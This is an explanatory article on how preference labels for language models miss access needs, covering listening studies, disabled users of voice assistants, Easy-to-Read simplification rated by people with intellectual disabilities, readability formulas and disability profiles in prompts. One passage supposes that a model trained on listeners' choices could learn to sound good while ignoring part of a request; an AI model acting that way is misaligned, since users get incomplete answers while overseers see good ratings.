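Listeners liked the combination of training and instructions best. In about three quarters of comparisons, they either preferred it to the original model or called a tie. It also beat instructions and samples alone, by 19 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 pairs of answers, so the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

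Shortening can't explain all of the improvement. Falcon's answers were already short, and its most successful version wrote slightly longer ones in much simpler language. Some answers became too short. When asked which nation had once colonized Goa, the trained Falcon answered only "Portugal", and the listener preferred a longer answer from GPT-4 that added related facts. GPT-4, given the instructions and samples, beat the trained Falcon overall, though it still used lists or unpronounceable symbols in 13.6% of its answers, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon.

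Written and spoken styles differ more in Japanese than in English, for instance in politeness markers and sentence endings. For *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated SpeechPref into Japanese and used it to train a model that takes spoken questions and writes answers for text-to-speech. They added many more pairs, which another AI model had scored for how well they suited speech.

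A language model then graded the answers to 34 questions from 1 to 5, where 3 meant accurate but in a written style and 4 meant natural spoken Japanese. The original model scored 2.91. Instructions alone raised this to 2.94, training alone to 2.97, and both together to 3.44. Average length fell from 326 words to 78. On a test of written answers, training lowered the score slightly, from 3.97 to 3.78.

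These results are weaker evidence about listeners than the English results. The grader worked from text, and the only person who checked anything by ear was a native speaker who listened to the reference answers. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that English-speaking listeners' choices would hold for a translation, but translation changes word order and rhythm, which affect how easily people follow speech.

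### One hundred prompts, read or heard

The most careful comparison of reading and hearing is *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026). The researchers took 100 prompts, each with two answers, from PRISM, the conversation dataset described earlier, and converted the answers to speech. They recruited 106 people in the United States and kept the ratings of 94, of whom 48 read the answers and 46 heard the same words spoken.

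Each person compared two answers to each of 20 prompts. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text, then received the two answers one after the other. They scored each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each answer to the end once before they could replay it. About nine people in each group scored each answer.

Readers' and listeners' average scores favored the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts. They disagreed when a user asked for an interesting fact about fishes, and one answer gave three facts while the other gave one. Readers scored the longer answer 82 and the shorter one 48, while listeners scored them 58 and 91. A reader praised the extra facts, but a listener complained that the answer "went off course".

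In another pair, a film recommendation ended with a stray piece of invented dialogue. Readers scored it 68, slightly above the other answer's 66. Listeners, who couldn't skip the dialogue, gave the recommendation 34 and the other answer 75. This pair and the fish pair were among the three largest disagreements in the study, so they show how reading and hearing can differ but not how much they usually do.

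The remaining case shows a risk of relying on listeners. A user had asked for a six-month wrestling story, and one answer crowned the champion after three months and broke off before the end. Readers penalized it, but listeners scored it 90 and praised the storytelling. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that a plot's structure is harder to check while listening to 72 seconds of narration than while glancing at text. If so, a model trained only on listeners' choices could learn to sound good while ignoring part of a request, and Ade might not notice.

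Longer answers scored higher with both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. This seems to conflict with the study by Cho and colleagues, whose listeners mostly objected to excess length. PRISM's 50-word limit probably explains the discrepancy, since GPT-4's answers in that study were often much longer. Listeners may want more than a bare reply but much less than a page.

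Listeners also chose a winner on smaller differences in score. The median gap between the two answers was 20 points when listeners chose a winner, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who turned the scores into preference labels and counted every gap under 25 points as a tie would discard more than half of the listeners' choices but fewer than half of the readers'. The flat synthetic voice may explain part of the difference, because the listeners' median gap moved closer to the readers' when Broukhim and colleagues used a more expressive voice.

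Each comparison took 136 seconds when people listened to the answers and 79 seconds when they read them. At the study's pay of $12 an hour, each comparison cost about 45 cents in wages for listening and 26 cents for reading. Listeners didn't rate the task as any harder.

### What agreement on 53 prompts means

A match on 53 prompts is about what coin tosses would produce, but it doesn't show that hearing an answer completely changes which one people prefer. Two groups of readers also disagree with each other, and the figure means little without knowing how often.

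Broukhim and colleagues provide this baseline in an appendix for 30 of the prompts. They repeatedly split each group in half at random and compared the winners. The two halves agreed an average of 54% of the time among readers and 56% among listeners. Readers and listeners therefore agreed with each other almost as often as two halves of the same group did.

A half-group has only four or five raters per answer, so its averages are less steady than a full group's. A standard correction for group size suggests that two full groups with identical preferences would agree on about 59% of prompts. The observed 53% is lower by only a little more than one standard error. The 59% baseline is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 43% to 70%. Raters agreed less on those 30 prompts than on the full set, so the true baseline could be higher. The 53% figure alone therefore doesn't establish that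 listeners prefer different answers.

Other results in the study are better evidence that preferences sometimes change when answers are heard. A statistical model of the individual ratings fitted significantly better when it allowed the effect of hearing to vary between prompts. The effect on the gap between two answers' ratings had a standard deviation of 13 points across prompts. There was no consistent overall shift, so hearing strengthened the preference for an answer on some prompts and weakened or reversed it on others.

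Disagreements were most common on prompts that made sense only after the previous message, such as replies to the model's questions. The winner changed between reading and hearing on 68% of these 40 prompts and 35% of the rest. This might mean that listeners care more about whether an answer continues the conversation. The experiment's design could also explain it, since listeners had to read the conversation and then switch to audio. In a follow-up with 45 new raters, the researchers played the conversation aloud too. When one voice read everything, listeners still declared winners on smaller gaps than readers did, but this difference mostly disappeared when each speaker had a separate voice.

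The hypothetical vote described earlier assumed that listeners chose the formatted answer only 10% of the time. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, listeners preferred the original model's answer outright in about a quarter of its comparisons with the best adapted version. If listeners chose the formatted answer 25% of the time and still made up 4% of the raters, the pooled rate would rise from 0.58 to 0.586, and listeners would be even easier to outvote. However, neither study isolated formatting, so the figure for headings and lists remains unknown.

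### Listening speed and disabled listeners

None of these studies shows what disabled listeners prefer. Cho and colleagues don't report whether any of their raters had a disability, and mention blind people only when discussing who might benefit. The questionnaire that Broukhim and colleagues describe covers age, education, language and several other characteristics, but not disability.

The way people listened also matters. The main voice in the 2026 experiment spoke at about 158 words a minute, and raters couldn't skip ahead the first time through. This is similar to listening to a smart speaker or the voice mode that Ade uses. Lakshmi uses a screen reader at her computer, where she can choose the speed and jump to the next heading. A model trained on labels from people who only press play might learn to drop the headings she relies on.

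Experienced screen reader users can set speech to as much as 500 words a minute, according to *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021). At that speed, the 180-word answer takes 22 seconds instead of 72. The study tested online how fast 1,409 volunteers, 268 of them visually impaired, could follow synthetic speech. Participants heard single words, yes-or-no questions such as "Do all animals speak fluent French?", and short sentences to write down. The software played each clip once and adjusted the speed based on how well the person did.

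Visually impaired participants had an average listening rate of 301 words a minute, and sighted participants 297. Rates varied widely with age and experience within the visually impaired group, fewer than half of whom used a screen reader. On the screen reader's 1-to-100 speed scale, each additional year of use was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points for a 25-year-old but almost none for a 50-year-old. Bragg and colleagues suspect that people who start young learn fast listening more easily, but the study compared different people rather than following them over time.

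A practised user might therefore accept a long answer that would exhaust someone who had recently lost their sight. This is plausible but untested, because understanding a short question at high speed is different from wanting to hear an explanation that way. Bragg and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that blind users prefer normal speeds when they talk with a conversational agent, so the same person could want fast speech from a screen reader and slower speech from an assistant.

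Slowing speech down isn't a general solution either. Jiao, Steinfeld and Eskenazi (2024) played spoken navigation instructions to 198 people, 80 of whom reported a disability. Slower speech helped participants remember numbers but not nouns. The study measured memory, not which of two answers people would choose.

### Speaking to the model

For Ade, problems can begin before the model writes anything. Suppose he asks, "How late can I drink coffee, if I go to bed at nine?" and pauses in the middle. If the assistant takes the pause as the end of his turn, the model receives only the first half. A rater comparing responses from this exchange would see the shortened question and two answers to it. Even a careful rater might not realize that neither answers what Ade meant to ask.

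*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter. A recurring complaint was that voice assistants stopped listening during repetitions, long pauses or blocks, in which a word won't come out. About 42% of respondents didn't use voice-based AI tools at all. The researchers recruited through speech therapists' networks, so the figure may not hold for everyone who stutters. Many respondents also stuttered more in formal situations or with certain people, so an assistant that works for someone at home might not work for them at their job.

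*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found that people with dementia spoke more slowly. It recommends that software wait longer before treating a turn as finished. A long wait would annoy a fast speaker, so the delay probably needs to adapt to the user. The paper also suggests showing clearly when the system is listening.

Some people adapt to the software instead. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that they slow down, replace words or change their pronunciation, and describes this as tiring emotional labor. If the effort succeeds, the prompt looks like any other, and a preference dataset doesn't show how hard it was to produce.

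Speech recognition errors are also hard to catch by ear. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* gives the example of "lost my sight" and "lost my site", which a screen reader pronounces identically. It cites a study in which sighted people missed about half of the errors when they reviewed their dictated text by listening. A blind user who misses the "site" error may get a puzzling answer about websites and blame the model.

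People who can't easily type still need a way to fix the errors they notice. *AdaptType* (Kong, Pavani and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people with upper-body motor impairments who entered text in virtual reality. When participants could correct dictated text with another method that suited them, the failure rate fell from 15.1% to 2.0%. They could point with their eyes, head, hand or a finger, and choose a movement to select a key. No single combination would have suited everyone, because some people can move an arm but not their fingers, and others the reverse. Typing in virtual reality is harder than typing on a phone, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to chat applications.

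Listeners can also have difficulty going back to an earlier answer. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners returned to the first answer after hearing the second in 23% of comparisons. They had a replay button, but someone using a smart speaker has to ask for a repeat and be understood. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-term case study of voice assistant use in Down syndrome, found that having to restart the interaction each time made longer conversations hard to sustain. It suggests that assistants based on language models could help because they can keep track of earlier turns.

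Short answers can require users to speak more often. For speech, Cho and colleagues instructed the model to give only the first three to five steps of a long answer and then ask whether the user wants more. Listeners liked such questions. When they preferred the trained Falcon to the version with only instructions and samples, a better follow-up question was a factor 37% of the time. But the raters only had to listen. A person who stutters would have to speak again to get the rest, and might prefer one longer answer. The study compared single replies, so it couldn't measure the burden of the extra turn.

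### People whom voice shuts out

Speech can also prevent people from using an assistant at all. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing people to give commands to Amazon's Alexa on a device that captioned its replies. All of them used spoken English in daily life or were interested in using it with an assistant.

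Alexa made no recognition errors for ten of the participants. It got every word wrong for two, who often couldn't wake the device. The other eight had error rates between 0.6% and 31%. Several participants were surprised that it worked, and one said they "could have been doing this all along". Some deaf people may therefore be avoiding voice assistants that would understand them, though others have good reason to avoid them.

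Participants also had a researcher repeat their commands to Alexa, and used a touch screen to choose commands that a language model suggested. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, their own speech averaged 59.6, the repeated speech 62.5 and the touch screen 63.5. These differences weren't statistically significant, but with 20 people the study could have missed a moderate difference. Individuals also had strong preferences that the averages don't show. When asked which method was easiest, 45% chose the touch screen, 35% their own voice and 20% the repeated speech. Some disliked the delay when another person repeated their words, and others found the touch screen slow because the language model took about two seconds to respond to each choice.

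A voice-only assistant might suit Ade, but it would be useless to the two participants whose speech Alexa never recognized. Even participants whose speech Alexa recognized perfectly might need captions to follow the reply.

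## Plain language and readers with intellectual disabilities

Captions wouldn't help Sophie with answer B, because its wording is too hard for her. She needs simpler text, and a developer might try to teach a chat model to write it by asking people like her which of two answers they understand better. Researchers at the University of Zurich and their partners tried this with sentences from the news, and most of the labels they collected were close to random.

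### One sentence rewritten twice

Many people with intellectual disabilities sign consent forms they don't understand, as the Institute on Community Integration (2026), at the University of Minnesota, points out. The leaflet in a box of medicine can be just as hard. One might contain this sentence:

> Patients experiencing persistent drowsiness should refrain from driving and consult their physician before discontinuing treatment.

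A plain language version could be:

> If you keep feeling sleepy, don't drive. Talk to your doctor before you stop taking the medicine.

An Easy Language writer might try this:

> This medicine can make you sleepy.
>
> Do you feel sleepy a lot?
>
> Then do not drive.
>
> Do you want to stop taking the medicine?
>
> Talk to your doctor first.

The plain version replaces the formal words, addresses the reader directly and splits the sentence in two. The Easy Language version also states that the medicine causes the sleepiness, which the leaflet leaves unstated. It turns each condition into a question and puts each idea on its own line. At 29 words, it is almost twice as long as the original.

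European guidelines for Easy-to-Read cover wording, but they also call for familiar examples, descriptive headings and simple pictures with captions, as Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues summarize in *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments*. A text can carry the official European label only if experts and people with cognitive impairments have worked on it together. Raters who compare two texts without pictures can't show a preference for a version that has them.

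There is less evidence for these rules than their official status might suggest. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether the guidelines work. In *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*, Wilson, Irvine and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 studies and found that readers valued such material, but found little evidence that it was effective. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's answer is accessible because it follows the rules, and someone has to check whether readers with intellectual disabilities understand it.

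### Comprehension questions and difficulty ratings

A fluent reader finds all three versions of the leaflet easy. That reader can see that the first is formal, but has to guess which parts would stop Sophie, and common assumptions about this can be wrong. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) cites a German study in which 28 people with intellectual disabilities had hardly any trouble with negation or personal pronouns, although both are often thought too difficult.

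Säuberli and colleagues compared four ways of measuring text difficulty. They recruited 18 people with intellectual disabilities from an educational program in Austria, and 18 people without, most of them current or former students. Everyone read 12 German texts in a tablet app. Some were originals, some were simplified by trained professionals, and the rest were simplified by an automatic system built on mBART, an older language model. After each text, readers rated its difficulty on a five-point scale marked with words, colors and faces, then answered four multiple-choice questions with the text in view. The app also recorded how fast they read and how long they took to answer each question.

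The readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the other readers 92.8%. Each question had four options, so guessing would have produced about 25%. On 25 of the 48 questions, the other readers all answered correctly whichever version they read, so those questions couldn't show any difference between the versions for that group.

The researchers assumed that the professional simplifications were easier than the originals, and judged the four measures by how well they distinguished the two. Among readers with intellectual disabilities, correct answers did this best and difficulty ratings worst, though the differences between versions were small on every measure. The fluent readers' ratings clearly distinguished the two, which suggests that these readers can notice simpler writing even if they don't need it.

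Fluent readers rated the automatic texts no easier than the originals, while readers with intellectual disabilities rated them slightly easier. On the questions, the texts helped readers with intellectual disabilities only modestly and may have made fluent readers do slightly worse. A developer who relied on fluent readers' opinions would probably have rejected the system, while one who relied on the other group's opinions might have overrated it.

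The ratings worked so poorly partly because some people appear to have skipped texts. The app recorded speeds of up to thousands of words a minute, and readers with intellectual disabilities averaged 203, compared with 168 for fluent readers. Someone who has stopped reading can still tap a face, and researchers can't distinguish that rating from a considered one. On the questions, the same person would score about 25%, which researchers can recognize as guessing. The group also varied widely in reading-related skills, and the researchers had given no examples of what "very easy" meant because longer instructions would have been a burden.

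Readers can also like a text more without understanding it better. Säuberli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers with Down syndrome responded well to simplified texts, but their comprehension did not improve significantly. A preference label records only which text the rater liked better, and a rater can give one without reading either text.

### The same pairs, judged by target raters and experts

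The preference study by Gao and colleagues began with sentences from Austrian news reports. Three language models each wrote 20 simplifications of each sentence. Thirteen people with a background in computational linguistics looked through the results for two from the same model that stayed true to the original, simplified it in different ways and, where possible, gave the same amount of information.

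Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities judged the pairs on tablets. The researchers designed a very simple page for them, with two texts side by side and a button under each labeled, in German, "I understand this text better." A coordinator read the instructions aloud, showed the participants examples, and stayed in the room. Four experts in text simplification judged the same pairs, so each of the 3,009 pairs in the final dataset has at least one label from each group. To check consistency, the researchers showed each rater roughly 40 to 45 pairs a second time, with the sides shuffled.

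| | Target raters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of raters | 15 | 4 |
| Agreement with own earlier choice | −0.05 to 0.30 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| Agreement with others in the group | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| Chose the left-hand text | 36.65% | 47.44% |
| Pairs judged per hour (final test) | 60 | 180 |

An agreement score of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The self-agreement scores cover only ten of the 15 target raters, because the researchers had no usable repeats from the other five. The median is 0.05, so a typical target rater repeated their earlier choice about 53% of the time. The most consistent expert did so about 88% of the time.

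With so few repeats, each score has a standard error of around 0.15, so nine of the ten target raters can't be distinguished from someone tossing a coin. The tenth, who scored 0.30, probably can be, and is close to the least consistent expert, who scored 0.38.

The preference for the right-hand side can't come from the texts, since the software placed them at random. If raters always chose the right-hand text on some share of the pairs, q, and split evenly on the rest, the left-hand text would win (1 − q)/2 of the time. Setting this to 36.65% gives a q of about 27%, so the side determined the choice on at least 27% of the pairs. Every rater may have sometimes tapped the text they had read last, or four of the 15 may have tapped the right-hand button every time. Both would produce the same average, but a developer would need to treat the two cases very differently.

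### Models trained on each group's labels

Gao and colleagues next used DPO to train each of the three models twice, once on the target raters' labels and once on the experts'. On pairs not used in training, the models trained on expert labels favored the text an expert had chosen 61% of the time. The models trained on target labels favored the text a target rater had chosen 52%, 51% and 44% of the time.

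Inconsistent labels make such a test hard to pass, whatever the model has learned. Suppose a rater has a real favorite in every pair but picks it only with probability p. The rater repeats a choice by picking the favorite both times or missing it both times. If κ (kappa) is the rater's agreement with their own earlier choices, this works out to

p = (1 + √κ) / 2

The ten target raters' average κ of 0.07 means that even a perfect model of their preferences would match at most about 63% of their labels. For the experts, the limit is about 88%. The models trained on expert labels gained 11 of the 38 points available above the 50% chance level. Gaining the same share of the target raters' 13 available points would give about 54%. With around 300 test labels, the standard error is 3 points, so the results of 52% and 51% are roughly what noise alone would produce, and only the 44% result is lower.

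Two of the three models improved, to 61% and 58%, when the researchers trained and tested them on data from only the four most self-consistent target raters. The third fell from 52% to 51%. For the two that improved, a smaller amount of more consistent data worked better than a larger amount of mixed data, but the test sets were also smaller, so the gains are uncertain.

Gao and colleagues tested whether expert labels, which are faster to collect, could replace target raters' labels. They compared the predictions of models trained on expert labels with the choices of the same four target raters. The predictions matched about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. This is the most direct evidence that specialists can't substitute for the people they write for, but it is limited by the raters' inconsistency and the size of the test. By the same arithmetic, the match would reach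 only about 56% even if these four raters had exactly the experts' preferences, and the test is too small to distinguish 56% from 50% with confidence. It shows that expert labels didn't help predict target raters' choices, but it doesn't prove that the two groups want different things.

In the last test, people compared texts from before and after preference training, with 50 pairs for each model. Three of the four experts preferred the trained versions overall. The four most consistent target raters did not significantly prefer any model trained on their group's labels, and chose the trained version 44% of the time. Two of them chose it in 59 of 150 pairs each, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred tries. So at least these two seem to have preferred the models as they were before preference training.

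### Why the labels were so inconsistent

Gao and colleagues report that target raters sometimes struggled because the two texts were very similar or both suitable. This may be partly because both texts in a pair came from a model that had already learned to simplify, so raters never had to choose between an easy text and an ordinary one. It may also be because fluent readers picked the pairs. They could see that one text split a sentence and the other paraphrased it, but that difference may not have changed what Sophie would understand. The experts' consistency shows only that the pairs differed in ways a specialist could see.

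The task may also have been too demanding. A rater has to understand two texts, judge how hard each was, and compare those judgments to choose well. Säuberli and colleagues gave their participants a memory test, in which readers with intellectual disabilities could repeat a median of 4.5 digits in order, compared with 7 for the other participants. Both texts stayed on the screen in the preference study, which reduced what raters had to remember, but they still had to read both to compare them properly. Raters' tendency to choose the text on the right fits this explanation, because choosing by position is easier than comparing the texts.

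To make the task easier, the researchers hid the original sentence from the target raters and from two of the experts. This was sensible, but those raters could not notice when a simplification had changed the meaning. In an example from the study, the original says that a member of parliament who used to be a club's treasurer is to become his party's finance officer. One simplification says that the club was the party itself. The other calls him a former member of parliament and leaves out that he was treasurer. A rater who sees only the two simplifications could prefer either without knowing that both are wrong. Even short sentences from political news are also hard to follow without the rest of the article.

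Most raters disagreed with their own earlier choices almost as often as they disagreed with other people's. Raters' disabilities and reading skills vary widely, so their needs may differ too. Differing needs could explain some of the disagreement among the few consistent raters, but not why one person chose differently when shown the same pair again.

It is also possible that most raters had no preference between most of these texts. This fits the repeated pairs well, but it doesn't fit the two raters who leaned clearly against the trained models, so it can't be true of everyone on every kind of pair.

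The existing data can't separate inconsistency caused by similar texts from inconsistency caused by the demands of the task. A small experiment could do this by having the same raters compare originals with professional simplifications, which differ far more than the pairs they saw. If their choices became consistent, the earlier pairs were too alike for them. If they still chose by the side a text appeared on, the comparison task would be the problem, and developers would need another way to ask for their preferences.

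### Absent preferences and differing preferences

Inconsistent answers are common among ordinary raters too. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the cases from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harmful prompts. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the model. In PluriHarms, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters.

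Ghafouri and colleagues sort such answers by their cause. Some people have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so it changes when something else stands out. An answer can also be a measurement artifact, for example when the rater misunderstood the task. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same when the comparison is repeated, reworded or shown in a different order.

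Personalizing a model or using a group-aware reward method helps only if raters have stable preferences that conflict. If they have no preference, these methods would fit a separate model to each person's noise. One of the four experts did have a stable preference that differed from the others'. This expert's agreement with their own earlier choices was 0.76, the highest in the study, and they chose the trained models' texts only 40% of the time, while the other three chose them 58% to 67% of the time. A developer could learn this expert's preference from their labels, but the typical target rater's labels contain no comparable preference to learn.

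A reader who has no preference between two texts may still need a simpler one. If Sophie can follow neither version of a sentence about a party's finance officer, she has no reason to prefer either, yet she needs a simpler text more than any of the experts do. She may also have no preference if she can follow both versions. Her labels would look equally random in both cases, but comprehension questions could tell the cases apart, because she would get most of the questions wrong in the first and most of them right in the second.

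Consistency is also a limited test because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, it can't reveal whether raters interpret the question differently. One target rater might take "I understand this text better" to mean that a text has fewer unknown words, and another that its topic is familiar. Both could answer consistently, but a developer who pooled their labels would be mixing two different measurements.

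### Readability formulas and lost meaning

Training on preference labels made the models' texts easier by one measure and less faithful by another. Gao and colleagues scored difficulty with a formula for German called the Vienna formula:

difficulty = 0.2744 × MS + 0.2656 × SL − 1.693

MS is the percentage of words with more than three syllables, and SL is the average number of words per sentence. A score of 4 means very easy and 15 very hard. BERTScore, used to estimate how much meaning survived, measures how closely a text resembles a professional's simplification of the same sentence, with 1 as the maximum. The table averages the results for the three models.

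| | Difficulty | Similarity to professional version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 6.2 | 0.90 |
| After training on target labels | 5.9 | 0.81 |
| After training on expert labels | 4.5 | 0.82 |

Training on the target raters' labels reduced similarity as much as training on the experts' labels, but improved readability very little. This may be why the two target raters preferred the earlier versions. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in BERTScore as a loss of meaning, although BERTScore doesn't measure meaning directly and a good simplification in unusual words can score low.

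The readability gain is also less certain than it looks, because the Vienna formula only counts. Cutting the average sentence from 16 words to 8 lowers the score by 2.1, whether the writer has split each sentence carefully or deleted half of it. The most common formula for English, Flesch-Kincaid, has the same weakness. It estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

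The original leaflet sentence scores 17.8 on the formula, the plain version 4.4 and the Easy Language version 1.7, which is a sensible ranking. But "If you keep feeling sleepy, don't drive. Stop taking the medicine" scores 3.7, better than the plain version, even though it gives the reader dangerous advice.

*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) points out that an answer can lose all its formal definitions and technical vocabulary without changing its Flesch-Kincaid grade.

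Readability scores don't predict ease of reading well. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared how much simplifying a text changed its readability score with how much easier it became to read, as measured by eye movements. Traditional formulas, newer scoring models and scores from language models mostly correlated weakly with the eye movements, and two commercial systems did especially badly. Simple properties of words, such as their length, frequency and predictability, usually did as well as the best scoring methods or better. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) adds that researchers have paid little attention to whether readability measures match human judgments of simplified text.

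Developers continue to use these scores because they are easy to compute. *SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) presents a website that rewrites texts for five audiences, and evaluates it with readability formulas and measures of overlap with reference texts. With GPT-4o, the texts for scientists scored at grade 6.3 and those for the general public at 6.2, so by this measure the system barely distinguished between the two audiences. In the paper's sample rewrite of a research summary, the error rate for a program's single best guess became "making a mistake only 37.5% of the top time". The new version has shorter words but no clear meaning, which a readability formula can't detect.

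Faithfulness isn't always easy to define. Ayesh and colleagues counted it as an error when a small model changed "2000 people" to "many people". An Easy Language writer might make the same change on purpose, because large numbers are hard for some readers. The change would do little harm in a report about a festival, but it would matter if the reader needed the number. The loss was clearer in the study by Säuberli and colleagues, where the automatic system had removed the information needed to answer 9 of the 48 questions.

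### Adding disabled raters to the pool

Recruiting people with intellectual disabilities to compare answers might, alone, have almost no effect on the pooled result. In the earlier hypothetical vote, listeners made up 4% of raters and rejected the formatted answer 90% of the time, but they lowered its pooled rate only from 60% to 58%. If that 4% were instead people with intellectual disabilities who picked the answer they needed only 63% of the time, the ceiling calculated above, the rate for the other answer would fall only from 60% to 59%.

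Quality checks could then remove most of the target raters. A rule requiring self-agreement of at least 0.2 would have kept all four experts but only one of the ten target raters who had a self-agreement score. The developer could truthfully report having recruited disabled raters, even though their ratings would have almost no effect on the trained model.

These labels can still be useful even though they are noisy. If 200 of them concerned the same clear difference, such as whether a text explains its hard words, a 63% preference would be more than three standard errors above chance. Collecting them at 60 pairs an hour would take less than four hours of rating time. Gao and colleagues' data are harder to use because the pairs differed in many ways at once and the raters showed no shared preference.

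Trained judges can also disagree about simplified text, so developers shouldn't rely on experts alone. When Ledoyen and colleagues had three trained linguistics students check model-written texts against 36 criteria, most of them from the European guidelines, the students' average agreement was 0.07. Combining the criteria raised it to 0.20. Ledoyen and colleagues suggest that the criteria were too many and too abstract, and they recommend collecting preferences from both expert writers and people with cognitive disabilities. Their result and the Austrian one suggest that developers should first check whether a question gets consistent answers from the people they ask.

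Readers can also take part without comparing texts. Šveřepa and El Amrani, in *We Want to Understand the World We Live In*, write that people with intellectual disabilities now work as editors of Easy-to-Read texts. An editor can point to the word that stopped them and ask what it means, so the writer learns far more than from a vote. Developers could also ask raters about one answer at a time, as Gao and colleagues propose, or test whether raters understood the answer.

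Better models might also help, by producing texts that differ more and contain fewer mistakes. Säuberli and colleagues expected newer language models to beat the one they tested, and Gao and colleagues used small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Adults recruited online had a median comprehension score of 4 after reading a hospital letter written by GPT-4, against 2 for a conventional letter. For medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 for the GPT-4 letter and 3 for the conventional one. But GPT-4 is far behind current models, and neither group consisted of people with intellectual disabilities. The gain was larger among the general public than among the students, who probably needed the help less, so we can't assume it would be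 the same for Sophie. A developer could find out without a large project by repeating Säuberli and colleagues' test with a current model's answers. That test needed 36 readers, three sessions each and a set of multiple-choice questions.

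## Stating the need in the prompt or fixing it in the interface

Sophie could also ask the model for easier words. Chat models follow instructions about style, and software can remove symbols and tag headings after the model writes an answer. If these two methods work well enough, it hardly matters that preference labels miss access needs, because the labels would only set a default that people could change.

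There is good evidence for this objection. In the listening study by Cho and colleagues, written instructions and a few sample answers made GPT-4's replies much shorter without extra training. A need stated in the prompt also reaches the reward model, which receives the prompt but usually nothing else about the user. If a rater picks the shorter of two answers to "I'm listening to this, so keep it short," the reward model can learn to favor short answers to requests like that without favoring them for everyone. But this requires training prompts that include such requests and raters who can judge the answers. A sighted rater can't easily check a JAWS shortcut, even if the prompt mentions JAWS.

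### Describing the user to the model

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested how GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 respond when told that a user has ADHD, autism or dyslexia. The 24 prompts included planning tasks, technical questions, accounts of distress and requests for help with acting "normal". Each model answered three versions of every prompt. The first was the prompt alone. The second added a profile with the user's condition, traits and preferred format, level of detail and tone. The third included the profile and four directions: to use headings and lists instead of dense paragraphs, to break tasks into small steps, not to advise users to hide their traits, and to acknowledge the user's experience briefly before giving advice. With four profiles, this produced 576 answers.

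| Change from the prompt alone | Profile only | Profile and directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per answer | +39 | +84 |
| Headings per answer | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Words per numbered step | +6 | +13 |
| Score for advice to act "normal", GPT-5 | −3% | −36% |
| Score for advice to act "normal", Claude | +4% | −44% |

Both models clearly responded, and the profile alone produced about 70% of the extra headings. But the profile included a preferred format, so the models didn't have to work out from a diagnosis that headings might help.

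The benchmark measures whether models follow directions much better than it measures whether users benefit. The directions asked for headings, so the extra headings show that the models followed them. The researchers wrote the profiles from earlier studies, and no neurodivergent person rated an answer. Some of the changes may have been unwelcome. The four directions don't ask for longer answers or emojis, yet answers became 22% longer and went from almost no emojis to about one each, which a screen reader would probably read aloud by name. The 192 baseline answers also came from only 48 different inputs, because without a profile the input is the same for all four imagined users.

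Two language models scored the answers for harm. They agreed well on whether an answer encouraged people to act "normal", but not on whether it was condescending or stereotyped, so the benchmark can't show whether a model talks down to people who disclose a diagnosis. The scores for advice to act "normal" started low, at 0.78 for GPT-5 and 0.56 for Claude on a scale from 0 to 4. Other figures in the paper imply that the directions nearly halved both scores.

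In one prompt, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without context, both models gave tips for fitting in at meetings. With the directions, both replied that acting normal wasn't the goal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Gupta and Buryi based this direction on research that links hiding autistic traits to psychological harm, and it may well lead to better advice. But someone with a meeting tomorrow might still want the tips, and in this test the researchers made that choice for the user.

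The difference between the second and third conditions matters for other access needs. Given a profile, the models used more headings, but they changed their advice only when told explicitly what to avoid. Something similar may explain why the blind people whom Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed told ChatGPT and Gemini they were blind and still got instructions to click the green button. Lakshmi would probably get better help by writing "name every button and give me the keyboard command" than "I'm blind". This is a guess based on one benchmark and a set of interviews, but she could test it in a few minutes.

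### When the prompt mentions a disability

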